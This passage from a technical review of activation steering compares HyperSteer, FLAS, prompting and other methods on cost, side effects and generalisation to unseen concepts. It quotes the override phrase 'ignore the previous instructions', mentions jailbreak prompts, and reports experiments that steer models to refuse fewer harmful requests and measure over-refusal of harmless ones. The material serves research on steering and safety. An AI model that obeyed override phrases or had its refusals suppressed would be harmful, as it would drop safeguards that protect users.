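| No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 | – |
| DiffMean | 35.9 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 57.0 | One vector |
| SAE | 36.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 | 57.5 | One vector |
| HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 182.3 | 57.9 | 2.62 and 9.17 billion |
| FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 93.6 | 79.5 | 98 and 255 million |

In the 2B model, HyperSteer makes prompt processing take 3.5 times as long, but this happens once per request and adds only 0.09 seconds. FLAS makes each token take about 50% longer to generate. A 128-token answer takes 4.4 seconds without steering, 4.6 with HyperSteer and 6.7 with FLAS. FLAS is faster than HyperSteer only for answers of up to four tokens.

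Much of the delay in FLAS may come from its code. Running the FlowBlock three times is comparable to adding three layers to a 26-layer model, which should slow each token by about 12%. Jin and colleagues write that they haven't optimised the code, and they expect optimisation to cut the slowdown to 25–30% in the 2B model.

HyperSteer's larger drawback is its memory use. Its hypernetwork for the 2B model has as many parameters as 1.1 million steering vectors. The FlowBlock in FLAS has the same number of parameters as 42,000 vectors, so it is also larger than a complete dictionary of 16,000 vectors. The shallower hypernetworks that Sun and colleagues tested would need much less memory.

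Prompting adds no parameters. The model has to read the steering prompt with each request, and Jin and colleagues didn't time this.

### Is supervised steering still expensive?

For the concepts in AxBench, the data for a supervised vector costs less than a cent, training takes a few seconds, and judging costs perhaps two cents. The description "costly per concept" no longer fits when a language model writes the examples and the base model has 2 billion parameters, though it was fair when researchers had to assemble a dataset for each behaviour.

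Both conditions can fail. A language model can't supply examples of a concept it has no information about, such as a company's unpublished house style, and it may refuse to write examples of others. If a person took five minutes over each of 72 examples, one concept would take six hours, and 16,000 would take 96,000 hours. Training also takes more compute as the base model gets larger. With 100 times as many parameters, each ReFT-r1 vector would need about 100 times the compute, so training 16,000 vectors would occupy a single A100 for about four months, if the model fitted on it. A HyperSteer hypernetwork for such a model would also be larger.

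Even when a supervised vector requires few resources, it takes minutes to prepare, while HyperSteer and FLAS accept a new description within about a tenth of a second. The delay matters little to someone building a fixed dictionary, who can prepare every vector in advance, but it is a problem for a service that lets users type any concept, because they would have to wait for a training run.

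## Side effects and the comparison with prompting

A steering vector can change behaviour outside the three qualities that AxBench rates, such as how often the model solves a maths problem or refuses a dangerous request. A steering prompt can do the same, so a fair comparison has to measure the side effects of both methods.

### Why prompting is the main rival

Developers train chat models extensively to follow written instructions. For this reason, Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, describes prompting as the default way to control a model and advises researchers to start with it as a baseline. (Wu is also the lead author of AxBench.)

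A steering prompt adds little computation or memory use. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, and attending to 100 extra tokens adds roughly 50 million, or less than 0.4%. The model also stores intermediate results for every token in its context. A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of that storage in a 4,096-token context, and a smaller share in a longer one. A steering vector uses less computation and memory, but the saving is small, and *On representation steering* points out that vectors require extra files and integration work.

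Users can adjust the strength of steering directly, for example by raising the steering factor from 1 to 1.2, whereas they can adjust a prompt only through its wording, such as "mention legal terms occasionally". However, Wu and colleagues found that the instruction rating falls steadily as the factor rises.

Steering with a vector also leaves no text in the context. Later text, such as a user's "ignore the previous instructions", can override a steering prompt, but it can't override a vector in the same way. *On representation steering* cites RePS vectors that keep suppressing a concept under jailbreak prompts that defeat suppression by prompting. Prompting scored higher in the ordinary suppression tests, so this advantage matters mainly when someone is trying to get around the restriction.

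For practical use, it is fair to compare steering with prompting, because users need whichever works better on the model they have. Prompting does have an advantage, since developers train models to follow prompts but rarely train them to respond to an added vector. This matters more when researchers use steering to study how a model represents a concept, because a vector can perform worse than a prompt and still show that the model has a usable direction for the concept. Even so, steering also benefits from instruction tuning, since the steered model still has to answer the user's request.

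### How SteerScope measures side effects

Yang and colleagues built an evaluation suite called SteerScope and used it to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen are activation steering methods, and the other four are LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting.

Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects. Three others measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data, and the last is AxBench's concept rating. To save compute, the researchers ran the more demanding side-effect tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts.

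| Side-effect metrics | Source of the questions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction rating and fluency rating | AlpacaEval | 500 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 500 |
| Choosing a true statement over a plausible false one | TruthfulQA | 500 |
| Social bias, in ambiguous and in clear situations | BBQ | 500 |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE | 50 |
| Easy mathematics | MATH | 50 |
| Following checkable instructions | IFEval | 50 |
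| Complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones | JailbreakBench | 50 |

The model takes each test while a method steers it toward an unrelated concept. It might answer a chemistry question while a vector pushes it toward legal terminology. Ideally, the steering wouldn't change its score.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics into one composite:

composite = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

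The range is 2 for the two ratings and 1 for the other metrics. The subtraction is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better, such as bias. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by 10% of their ranges on average.

Most steering methods have an adjustable factor, so a single composite can't describe them. The researchers run each of these methods at up to 14 factors and plot the composite against the concept rating. The resulting curve usually rises because stronger steering adds more of the concept and does more damage. Prompting has no factor, so it appears as a single point. A steering method would clearly beat prompting if any point on its curve had a higher concept rating and a lower composite.

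### No steering method beats prompting on both counts

On both models, every activation steering method that reached a higher concept rating than prompting also had a higher composite. PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model when applied at all layers. Its composites were 0.11 and 0.12.

PSR brings in more of the concept than prompting does, and some users may accept the damage in return, so prompting isn't better for every purpose. The next table shows how much each method changed AxBench's three ratings in the 9B model, averaged over 50 text concepts with English instructions. The first two rows show the two kinds of prompting.

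| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| PSR at all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

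The fixed sentence tells the model to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question". It brings in more of the concept than PSR does, but lowers the instruction rating more. Wording can therefore change a prompt's strength considerably, though less predictably than a steering factor would. In the 2B model, the same sentence was weaker than the prompts written for each concept. The SAE features lowered each of the other two ratings by more than they raised the concept rating.

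PSR's modest losses in this table seem to be only a small part of its damage. Its composite of 0.12 is an average over eleven metrics, so the total is 1.32. The instruction and fluency losses, each divided by its range of 2, contribute about 0.15 of that. If the 50 text concepts are typical, nearly 90% of the damage is in tests that AxBench doesn't include. This is how PSR can score higher overall than prompting on AxBench and still have worse side effects.

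Methods that learn from the model's output generally had better trade-offs than those that take a direction from activation statistics or a pretrained dictionary. Yang and colleagues suggest that training provides feedback on how the intervention changes the text, whereas a difference of averages is computed without that feedback.

### Does equal weighting decide the result?

The composite weights every metric equally, so a point of maths accuracy counts as much as a point of bias. A tutoring service and a bank would presumably choose different weights. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the weights by drawing a million random sets and checking whether, under each set, any other method had both a higher concept rating and a lower composite than prompting.

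In 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no steering method beat prompting when every set of metric weights was equally likely. When the draws concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two capabilities may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

Random weights can't correct for the choice of metrics. Of the eleven metrics, two measure social bias and two come from JailbreakBench, but none measures factual accuracy in long answers. Equal weights also don't give the metrics equal influence. A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions loses only 0.45 if it falls to guessing, whereas a fluent model that starts writing gibberish loses 1. Because the composite is an average, an improvement in one metric can hide damage in another.

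The metrics often rank the methods differently, especially in the 2B model. Refusal of harmless requests correlates weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics, perhaps because some interventions that damage a model's abilities also make it less likely to refuse anything.

Weak steering with some methods raised the 2B model's MMLU accuracy, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The direction wouldn't matter if any small disturbance could help. Yang and colleagues take the effect of direction as a sign that the concept itself interacts with the ability under test.

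### Entanglement

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call it entanglement when an intervention on one behaviour changes others. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse fewer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias. They then measured the effect on the other behaviours in their benchmark, which has 18 datasets covering nine areas.

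Their measure is the root mean square of the changes in every dataset outside the target area:

entanglement = √( mean of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Entanglement measures how much the other scores change, whether for better or worse. If one rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the entanglement is 0.1, whereas SteerScope's composite would be 0. Squaring the changes also gives large ones more influence.

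Social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations were the most vulnerable, degrading by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often made the models worse at moral judgements, by up to 26%. Llama's moral judgement was severely damaged, while Qwen's hardly changed.

Steering against hallucination also moved the models' political answers. Gemma's answers more often matched left-leaning opinions, and Llama's more often matched right-leaning ones. Across the models, the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. A developer who tested the vector only for hallucination would miss these shifts, and results from one model wouldn't predict their direction in another.

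Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition may be a cause, since pushing activations along one of several overlapping directions also moves them along the others. Their experiments don't establish this, because they measure behaviour and don't identify the overlapping directions. Some entanglement may also come from accidental differences between the positive and negative examples.

Reasoning was almost unaffected, with average entanglement below 2%. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that turns a written request into changes to several SAE features. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 171 MMLU questions, with written reasoning, in each of 14 requested styles such as "humorous" or "concise". GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

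| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No style request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| 70B | No style request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

The damage varied greatly between styles. In the 8B model, Auto Steer left accuracy at 61% for "persuasive" but reduced it to 32% for "humorous" and 25% for "educational", the latter equal to guessing among four options. An educational style hardly conflicts with explaining an answer, so the requested style probably didn't cause the errors.

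Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but their prompts barely changed the behaviour. In the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A prompt that changes behaviour so little is unlikely to do much harm. A fairer test would strengthen the prompts or weaken the steering until both changed behaviour by the same amount, but the study used Auto Steer only at its default strength. It also counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect broken formatting rather than lost knowledge.

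Steering strength may also explain much of the disagreement about reasoning. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

### Steering only where it is needed

Much of the damage comes from steering text that doesn't need it. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector and intervenes only if the two are similar enough. In SteeringSafety, CAST suppressed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It did poorly on social bias because those prompts resembled the ordinary requests used to calibrate the condition, so it often intervened when it should not have.

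Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a gate g between 0 and 1 for each token. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering function T:

h ← (1 − g) h + g T(h), where g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

If T adds αw, the result is h + gαw, so the gate scales the steering vector. A separate small classifier at each layer sets g. For reducing toxicity, these classifiers were trained to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. The gate then applies nearly the full intervention to tokens that look toxic and leaves harmless ones almost unchanged.

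They allowed each method to lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3% and to raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%. The table gives the percentage of toxicity remaining at each method's best strength within those limits. CAA is the method of Panickssery and colleagues, and LinEAS trains its changes to all the steered layers together.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
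|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

Adding DSAS to CAA removed 23% to 37% of the remaining toxicity. DSAS didn't always beat CAST, though. In the largest model, CAST left less toxicity than LinEAS with DSAS and didn't reduce MMLU accuracy.

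The researchers also steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons. The story turned into text about a programming class with CAA alone, but continued as a story with DSAS, even at twice the steering strength.

These gates are suited to removing something recognisable, such as toxicity or bananas. AxBench instead tests adding a concept to answers to unrelated instructions. A question about bread gives no sign that the answer needs legal terminology, so a gate that detects legal text would stay closed. When adding a concept, the steering strength has to depend on where the concept would fit, which PSR learns by imitating a prompt. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) instead adjusts the strength at each generation step according to how plausible the steered text is.

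### Side effects in a large library

With 16,000 vectors, there are too many outputs for people to read to find which vectors make the model worse at arithmetic, so the checks have to be automatic. For each fully tested concept, SteerScope's side-effect tests use 310 questions and requests at one factor, which would come to about 5 million for the whole library.

Those numbers are enough for comparing methods but not for judging single vectors. Each concept gets 20 MMLU questions, so at 70% accuracy the standard error is about 10 percentage points, and a vector that lowers accuracy by 10 points could easily look harmless. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes about 340 questions per vector. This is feasible for multiple-choice tests because the model only has to process each question. At 100 tokens per question, testing 16,000 vectors on Gemma-2-2B would take about seven and a half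 hours on one A100 running at a third of its peak speed.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because testing 16,000 vectors on eleven metrics gives 176,000 results. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 8,800 would wrongly indicate harm. Retesting the suspicious vectors would remove most of these, but it wouldn't catch side effects that nobody thought to measure, such as a change in political opinions caused by a vector meant to reduce hallucination.

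HyperSteer and FLAS compute each intervention on demand, so developers can only measure the average damage over a sample of descriptions. A user who types a new description can check for damage most directly by generating the answer again without steering and comparing the two.

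## Measuring generalisation to unseen concepts

HyperSteer and FLAS return an intervention for any description a user types. How far they extend coverage depends on how well those interventions work for concepts outside the training data.

### What can be new at test time

Suppose a generator has been trained on the concept "references to legal terminology" with English instructions. A tester could give it a new instruction, such as a question about baking bread, or a new concept, such as sea shanties. The tester could also reword the old concept as "make it sound like a lawyer wrote it", take concepts from people instead of SAE labels, or write the instruction in Korean.

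Sun and colleagues test 500 held-in concepts and 500 held-out concepts. Both tests use new instructions, but only the held-out concepts are missing from the training data. Jin and colleagues make the same division for FLAS. The training instructions come from Dolly-15K, a public set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test instructions come from AlpacaEval, so even the held-in test uses instructions from a new source. The last column of the table describes a test by Yang and colleagues that changes the language of the instruction.

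| New at test time | Held-in | Held-out | Language test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concept | No | Yes | No |
| Wording of the description | No | Only together with the concept | No |
| Source of the concepts | No | No | No |
| Language of the instruction | No | No | Yes |

None of these tests changes the wording of a description while keeping the concept the same. The held-out test uses descriptions of new concepts, but they're still automatic labels, often beginning with "references to" or "phrases related to". Few users would write that way. Someone could test the effect of wording by paraphrasing the descriptions of training concepts and comparing the scores with those for the originals.

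A network that can steer a model toward many concepts hasn't necessarily generalised to unseen ones. For example, Shi and colleagues trained UniSteer on a random subset of AxBench's training data that may include the ten concepts they tested, so its AxBench scores could be held-in scores.

### Which methods can take the held-out test

DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and RePS need labelled examples of a concept to compute its vector, so they can't be tested on unseen concepts. Sun and colleagues write that prompting is the only AxBench baseline that can be compared with HyperSteer on held-out concepts. SAE features arguably could be too, since they don't require labelled examples and AxBench takes its concepts from the features' labels.

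Supervised methods can still provide a reference score. For image generators, Maiorca and colleagues fitted each per-concept method on the concepts that HyperTransport hadn't trained on. All the methods changed the same parts of the image generator, with the same strength and type of formula, and HyperTransport still received example sentences for each test concept. The difference in scores therefore measures how much performance HyperTransport loses by predicting the intervention in one pass instead of fitting it to the concept.

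Sun and colleagues compare HyperSteer's score on held-out concepts with ReFT-r1's score on held-in concepts. Training ReFT-r1 on the 500 held-out concepts would allow both methods to be compared on the same concepts. This would take less than an hour on one A100, at about six seconds per vector for Gemma-2-2B.

### Scores against the number of training concepts

Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts and tested each resulting model on held-out concepts. Each tenfold increase in the number of training concepts raised the score by about the same amount. The cross-attention variant scored higher than the other two variants at every training-set size.

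On this trend, HyperSteer would need roughly 100,000 concepts or more to match prompting's score of 0.762 in the 2B model. Its score reached 0.608 as the number of concepts grew from 10 to 16,000, which is 3.2 tenfold increases. The score can't have started below 0, so each tenfold increase added at most 0.19 on average. The example answers for 100,000 concepts would cost only a few hundred dollars at AxBench's price, but the trend may not continue that far.

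Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on five sets of concepts with the same settings and tested each version on the same held-out concepts at a flow time of 2. The table also includes two standard deviations that they report for each version, one between the average scores of different concepts and the other between the scores of answers for the same concept.

| Training concepts | Held-out score | Spread between concepts | Spread within a concept |
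|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mostly near 0 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 500 | Below prompting | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1,862 | Below prompting | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 5,458 | Above prompting | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| About 16,000 | 1.015 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The score rises at every step and has not levelled off by 16,000 training concepts. FLAS passes prompting's score of 0.762 between 1,862 and 5,458 concepts, while HyperSteer is still below it at 16,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from the concept rating, and the instruction and fluency ratings stay about the same. More training concepts therefore help FLAS produce the requested concept but do not make its steering less disruptive.

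The crossing point depends on the steering strength. For the versions trained on 500 and 1,862 concepts, a longer flow time raised the concept rating substantially. Tuning the flow time for each version might move the crossing point to fewer concepts.

Each training concept comes with 72 example answers, so adding concepts also adds text, and the curves don't separate the two effects. A version trained on all 16,000 concepts with eight examples each would use about as much text as one trained on 1,800 concepts with 72 each. Comparing the two would show how much the variety of concepts matters.

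### Sampling error and differences between concepts

Jin and colleagues withheld 500 concepts from training but used only 100 of them for their main results. To find out how much the choice of 100 matters, they also scored FLAS on all 500 in the 2B model, where it averaged 1.003. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 100 concepts from the 500, and 95% of the samples had averages within about 0.038 of that figure.

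They also report averages for five samples of 100, ranging from 0.994 to 1.023. They describe the samples as disjoint, but the averages would then have a mean of 1.003. The actual mean is 1.010, so the samples must overlap. This doesn't affect the result from the 10,000 draws, but those draws all use a single trained network, so they don't show how much the score would change if someone trained FLAS again.

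FLAS's held-in and held-out scores in the 2B model differ by only 0.010. Each score has a standard error of about 0.024, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.034, so there is no measurable loss on unseen concepts. If the errors are similar in the 9B model, its loss of 0.072 is about twice the standard error of the difference and more likely to be real. HyperSteer's losses of 0.134 and 0.157 are too large to be due to chance.

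The spread between concepts also helps to answer a question that AxBench's averages leave open, which is whether a method works moderately well for all concepts or very well for some and not at all for others. If a share f of the concepts always score 0 and the average over all concepts is m, the variance between concepts is at least

m² · f / (1 − f)

The 500 held-out concepts have an average score of 1.003 and a standard deviation of 0.221, so the share f that fail completely can be at most 4.6%, or 23 concepts. For the version trained on 1,862 concepts, which scored below 0.762 and had a larger spread, the same formula allows more than 20% of concepts to fail completely. Training on more concepts therefore lowered the maximum possible share of complete failures.

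The standard deviation of 0.221 between concepts is partly random error. Each concept's average comes from ten answers, which adds an error of about 0.14. Without this error, the standard deviation would be about 0.18.

Individual answers still fail fairly often. On the 100 main test concepts, single answers score an average of 1.015, with a standard deviation of 0.495. Since the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, between 12% and 19% of the answers must have scored 0. These failures are spread over many concepts, so a user who gets one bad answer has little reason to give up on the concept. But each instruction gets only one answer per concept, so the data don't show whether asking the same question again would help.

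### Comparing held-out scores across papers

According to Jin and colleagues, the list of held-out concepts used for the earlier scores isn't public, so they drew their own. FLAS and HyperSteer were therefore scored on different held-out concepts. FLAS trained on nearly all of the 16,000 concepts, probably including about 97% of those held out for HyperSteer. Even if the old list were published, a fair test on it would require retraining FLAS without the concepts it contains.

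Prompting doesn't train on either of HyperSteer's lists, so the difference between its scores on them gives a rough estimate of how much the lists differ in difficulty. Its held-in and held-out scores differ by 0.031 in the 2B model and 0.016 in the 9B model. FLAS leads HyperSteer on held-out concepts by 0.407 in the 2B model and 0.179 in the 9B model, so a difference in difficulty between the lists is unlikely to explain its lead.

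The procedures also differ. The search for a steering factor favours HyperSteer, while FLAS may benefit from its longer answers. Judging only the first 128 tokens of FLAS's existing answers would largely remove the effect of length.

Jin and colleagues have published the exact lists of concepts behind their scores, so later researchers can withhold the same 500 concepts from training and report results on the same 100. They can also run prompting on those 100 concepts, which would settle whether FLAS's lead of 0.022 in the 9B model is real.

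### How new is a held-out concept?

The training and test concepts for HyperSteer and FLAS all come from labels of Gemma Scope features. If many of these labels are near-duplicates, a held-out concept may differ from a training concept only in its wording.

Several of the listed concepts are closely related. Sun and colleagues print the ten held-out concepts they used for smaller experiments, including "references to legal terminology and concepts related to law and justice" and "phrases related to employment contracts and compensation specifics". Ten concepts form only 45 pairs, so one pair this close suggests that a typical concept has hundreds of relatives among the 16,000, though an estimate from a single pair is very rough. Another of the ten, about "specific time references or moments", is close to one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "phrases indicating time indicators or duration".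 Jin and colleagues also give both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" as examples.

A random split leaves most concepts related to the held-out ones in the training set. If a held-out concept has one near-duplicate among the 16,000 concepts, there is a 97% chance that the 15,500 training concepts include it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measures redundancy among SAE features directly, although in image models. For each pair of related features, it divides the number of inputs that activate both by the number that activate at least one. About 1,700 features of an SAE trained on CLIP, and about 700 of one trained on DINO, had a ratio above 0.5 with their most similar related feature. The paper treats these features as potentially redundant and notes that automatic methods have trouble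 telling very similar features from truly redundant ones.

The same measurement on Gemma Scope would find only some of the relevant overlap, because a generator takes only the features' labels as input. Two features that activate on different texts can have almost the same label, and the generator would then treat them as almost the same concept.

Overlap could also explain part of the scaling curves. Suppose each held-out concept has five near-duplicates in the list, and a generator succeeds only if at least one of them is in its training set. The chance of success would be 15% with 500 training concepts, 46% with 1,862, 88% with 5,458 and nearly 100% with 15,500. The average score would rise steadily, as FLAS's does. The spread between concepts would be largest near 1,862 training concepts, where about half of the held-out concepts succeed, and FLAS's spread is also largest there.

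The match is weak evidence of copying, because a generator that gradually learned to interpret descriptions could produce the same pattern. But the curves do not rule out copying either. Adding concepts from the same list would raise the score on that list whether the generator copies or interprets descriptions. If the list contains nothing similar to sea shanties, however, only a generator that interprets descriptions would do much better on them.

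HyperSteer's results suggest that near-duplicates of training concepts don't make the held-out test easy. Its best version loses 18% of its score on unseen concepts in the 2B model, and the description-only version loses 27%. If nearly every held-out concept had a close match in the training set, and that match were enough to steer well, these losses should be much smaller.

### Stricter tests

One way to measure the effect of overlap is to compute how similar each held-out description is to its closest training description, then sort the held-out scores by this similarity. This requires no new training, since FLAS's 500 held-out concepts already have scores. If the least similar concepts score about as well as the rest, overlap probably explains little of the held-out performance. But a random split may leave too few dissimilar concepts for a clear answer.

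A stronger test would group the 16,000 descriptions by meaning and withhold whole groups from training. If everything about law, contracts and courts were removed, "legal terminology" would be much less similar to the remaining training descriptions. Deciding where a group ends would be difficult, because the generator might still learn a good deal about legal language from a description about formal documents.

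A nearest-concept baseline would measure how much of the held-out score a generator could get by copying from similar training concepts. The tester would give the generator the closest training description in place of each held-out concept's own, and the judge would still grade the answers for the held-out concept. If "phrases related to employment contracts" produced almost as much legal terminology as the correct description, the held-out score would be weak evidence that the generator can handle new concepts. ReFT-r1 vectors for the closest training concepts would be a weaker baseline, because they score only 0.509 in the 2B model even on their own concepts.

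Concepts written by people would test whether the generators work beyond SAE labels. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that label quality limits their dataset and call for collecting concepts from people or other high-quality sources. Jin and colleagues also leave broader collections of concepts to future work. Some suitable lists exist, including the Stack Exchange tags that Jørgensen and Hansen used and the 72 concepts in SteerEval, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. A list with categories makes it easy to withhold a whole category. For HyperTransport, Maiorca and colleagues had a language model write concepts in ten categories, such as "digital methods" and "environmental settings".

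Neither Sun and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report results with grouped splits, a nearest-concept baseline or human-written concepts. Work in other fields shows how such tests can be set up. *DiMaS* (2026) steers models that control robots and tests the steering on four levels of novelty:

1. It learns the steering on one task and tests it from new starting positions in the same task.
2. It learns from all the tasks in a group and tests from new starting positions in those tasks.
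3. It tests on new tasks from the same group.
4. It tests on tasks from a different group.

The paper notes that most steering research on this benchmark stops at the second level. The paper's method still worked at the third and fourth levels. AxBench's held-in test resembles the second level, and its held-out test resembles the third. A test like the fourth level would use concepts from a different source, and none has been published for HyperSteer or FLAS.

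*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests hypernetworks on puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a row of cells. The tests cover ten new combinations of rules seen separately in training, and each of the 14 rules in turn after training on the other 13. Giving the hypernetwork a label that identifies the rule improved its results on known rules, but a version given only solved examples did better on new rules. The method that scores best on familiar tasks can therefore generalise less well, so held-in scores are not a sound basis for choosing a steering generator.

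Combinations of concepts would be a useful test for steering too. A generator might work for legal terminology and sea shanties separately but fail on "a sea shanty about contract law". Such combinations are easy to write and unlikely to have near-duplicates among SAE labels.

### New languages

Yang and colleagues tested whether steering still works when the instruction is in another language. They used 50 text concepts and 20 instructions per concept, each in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. HyperSteer and FLAS had trained on these concepts, so this is a held-in test with a new language and doesn't measure generalisation to unseen concepts.

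For each language, the researchers subtracted the unsteered model's overall score from the steered model's. This prevents a model's general weakness in Korean, for example, from counting against the steering method. Retention is the average gain in the four other languages divided by the gain in English:

retention = average gain in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish / gain in English

The next table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. In each cell with an arrow, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. PSR here is the version that intervenes at all layers.

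| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 1.00 |
| PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.30 | 0.66 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.34 | 0.57 |
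| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.62 → 0.26 | 0.43 |

HyperSteer and FLAS lose their gains in different ways. HyperSteer includes the concept as well as it does in English, but its answers follow the instruction less closely and are less fluent. ReFT-r1 shows the same pattern, and RePS retains 0.57, the same as HyperSteer. This weakness therefore seems to come from adding a vector at one layer, and generating the vector from a description doesn't appear to make it worse.

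For FLAS, the main change is in the concept gain, which falls by more than half. Its instruction loss is slightly smaller than in English, perhaps because it changes the answers less. The concept gain may fall because FLAS computes the direction for each token from that token's activation. Its training instructions are in English, so activations on Chinese or Korean text may be unlike those it learned to steer. HyperSteer's vector also depends on the instruction's activations, but HyperSteer then applies the same vector to every token. The averages don't show whether FLAS does better in Italian and Spanish, which are closer to English, than in Chinese and Korean.

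Both generators do better in the 9B model, where HyperSteer retains 0.76 and FLAS 0.70, compared with 0.95 for prompting. FLAS's concept gain falls by only 12%, from 1.15 to 1.01, and most of its loss comes from the instruction and fluency ratings. The larger model may represent different languages more similarly. Yang and colleagues also used a flow time of 2 in the 9B model but 2.5 in the 2B model, which is longer than any in FLAS's training.

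Retention can be misleading when it is reported without the size of the gain. In the 9B model, linear probes have the highest retention of any method, at 1.23, but their gain is only 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages. Prompting's gain in the other languages is 0.98.

The generators in this test were trained on only 500 concepts, compared with about 16,000 for the published versions. Training on more concepts might help in other languages, but if all the examples are still in English, it would not expose the generator to activations on Korean text. Translating some of the training examples would address this more directly, and would also show whether the problem lies in the training data or in the method.
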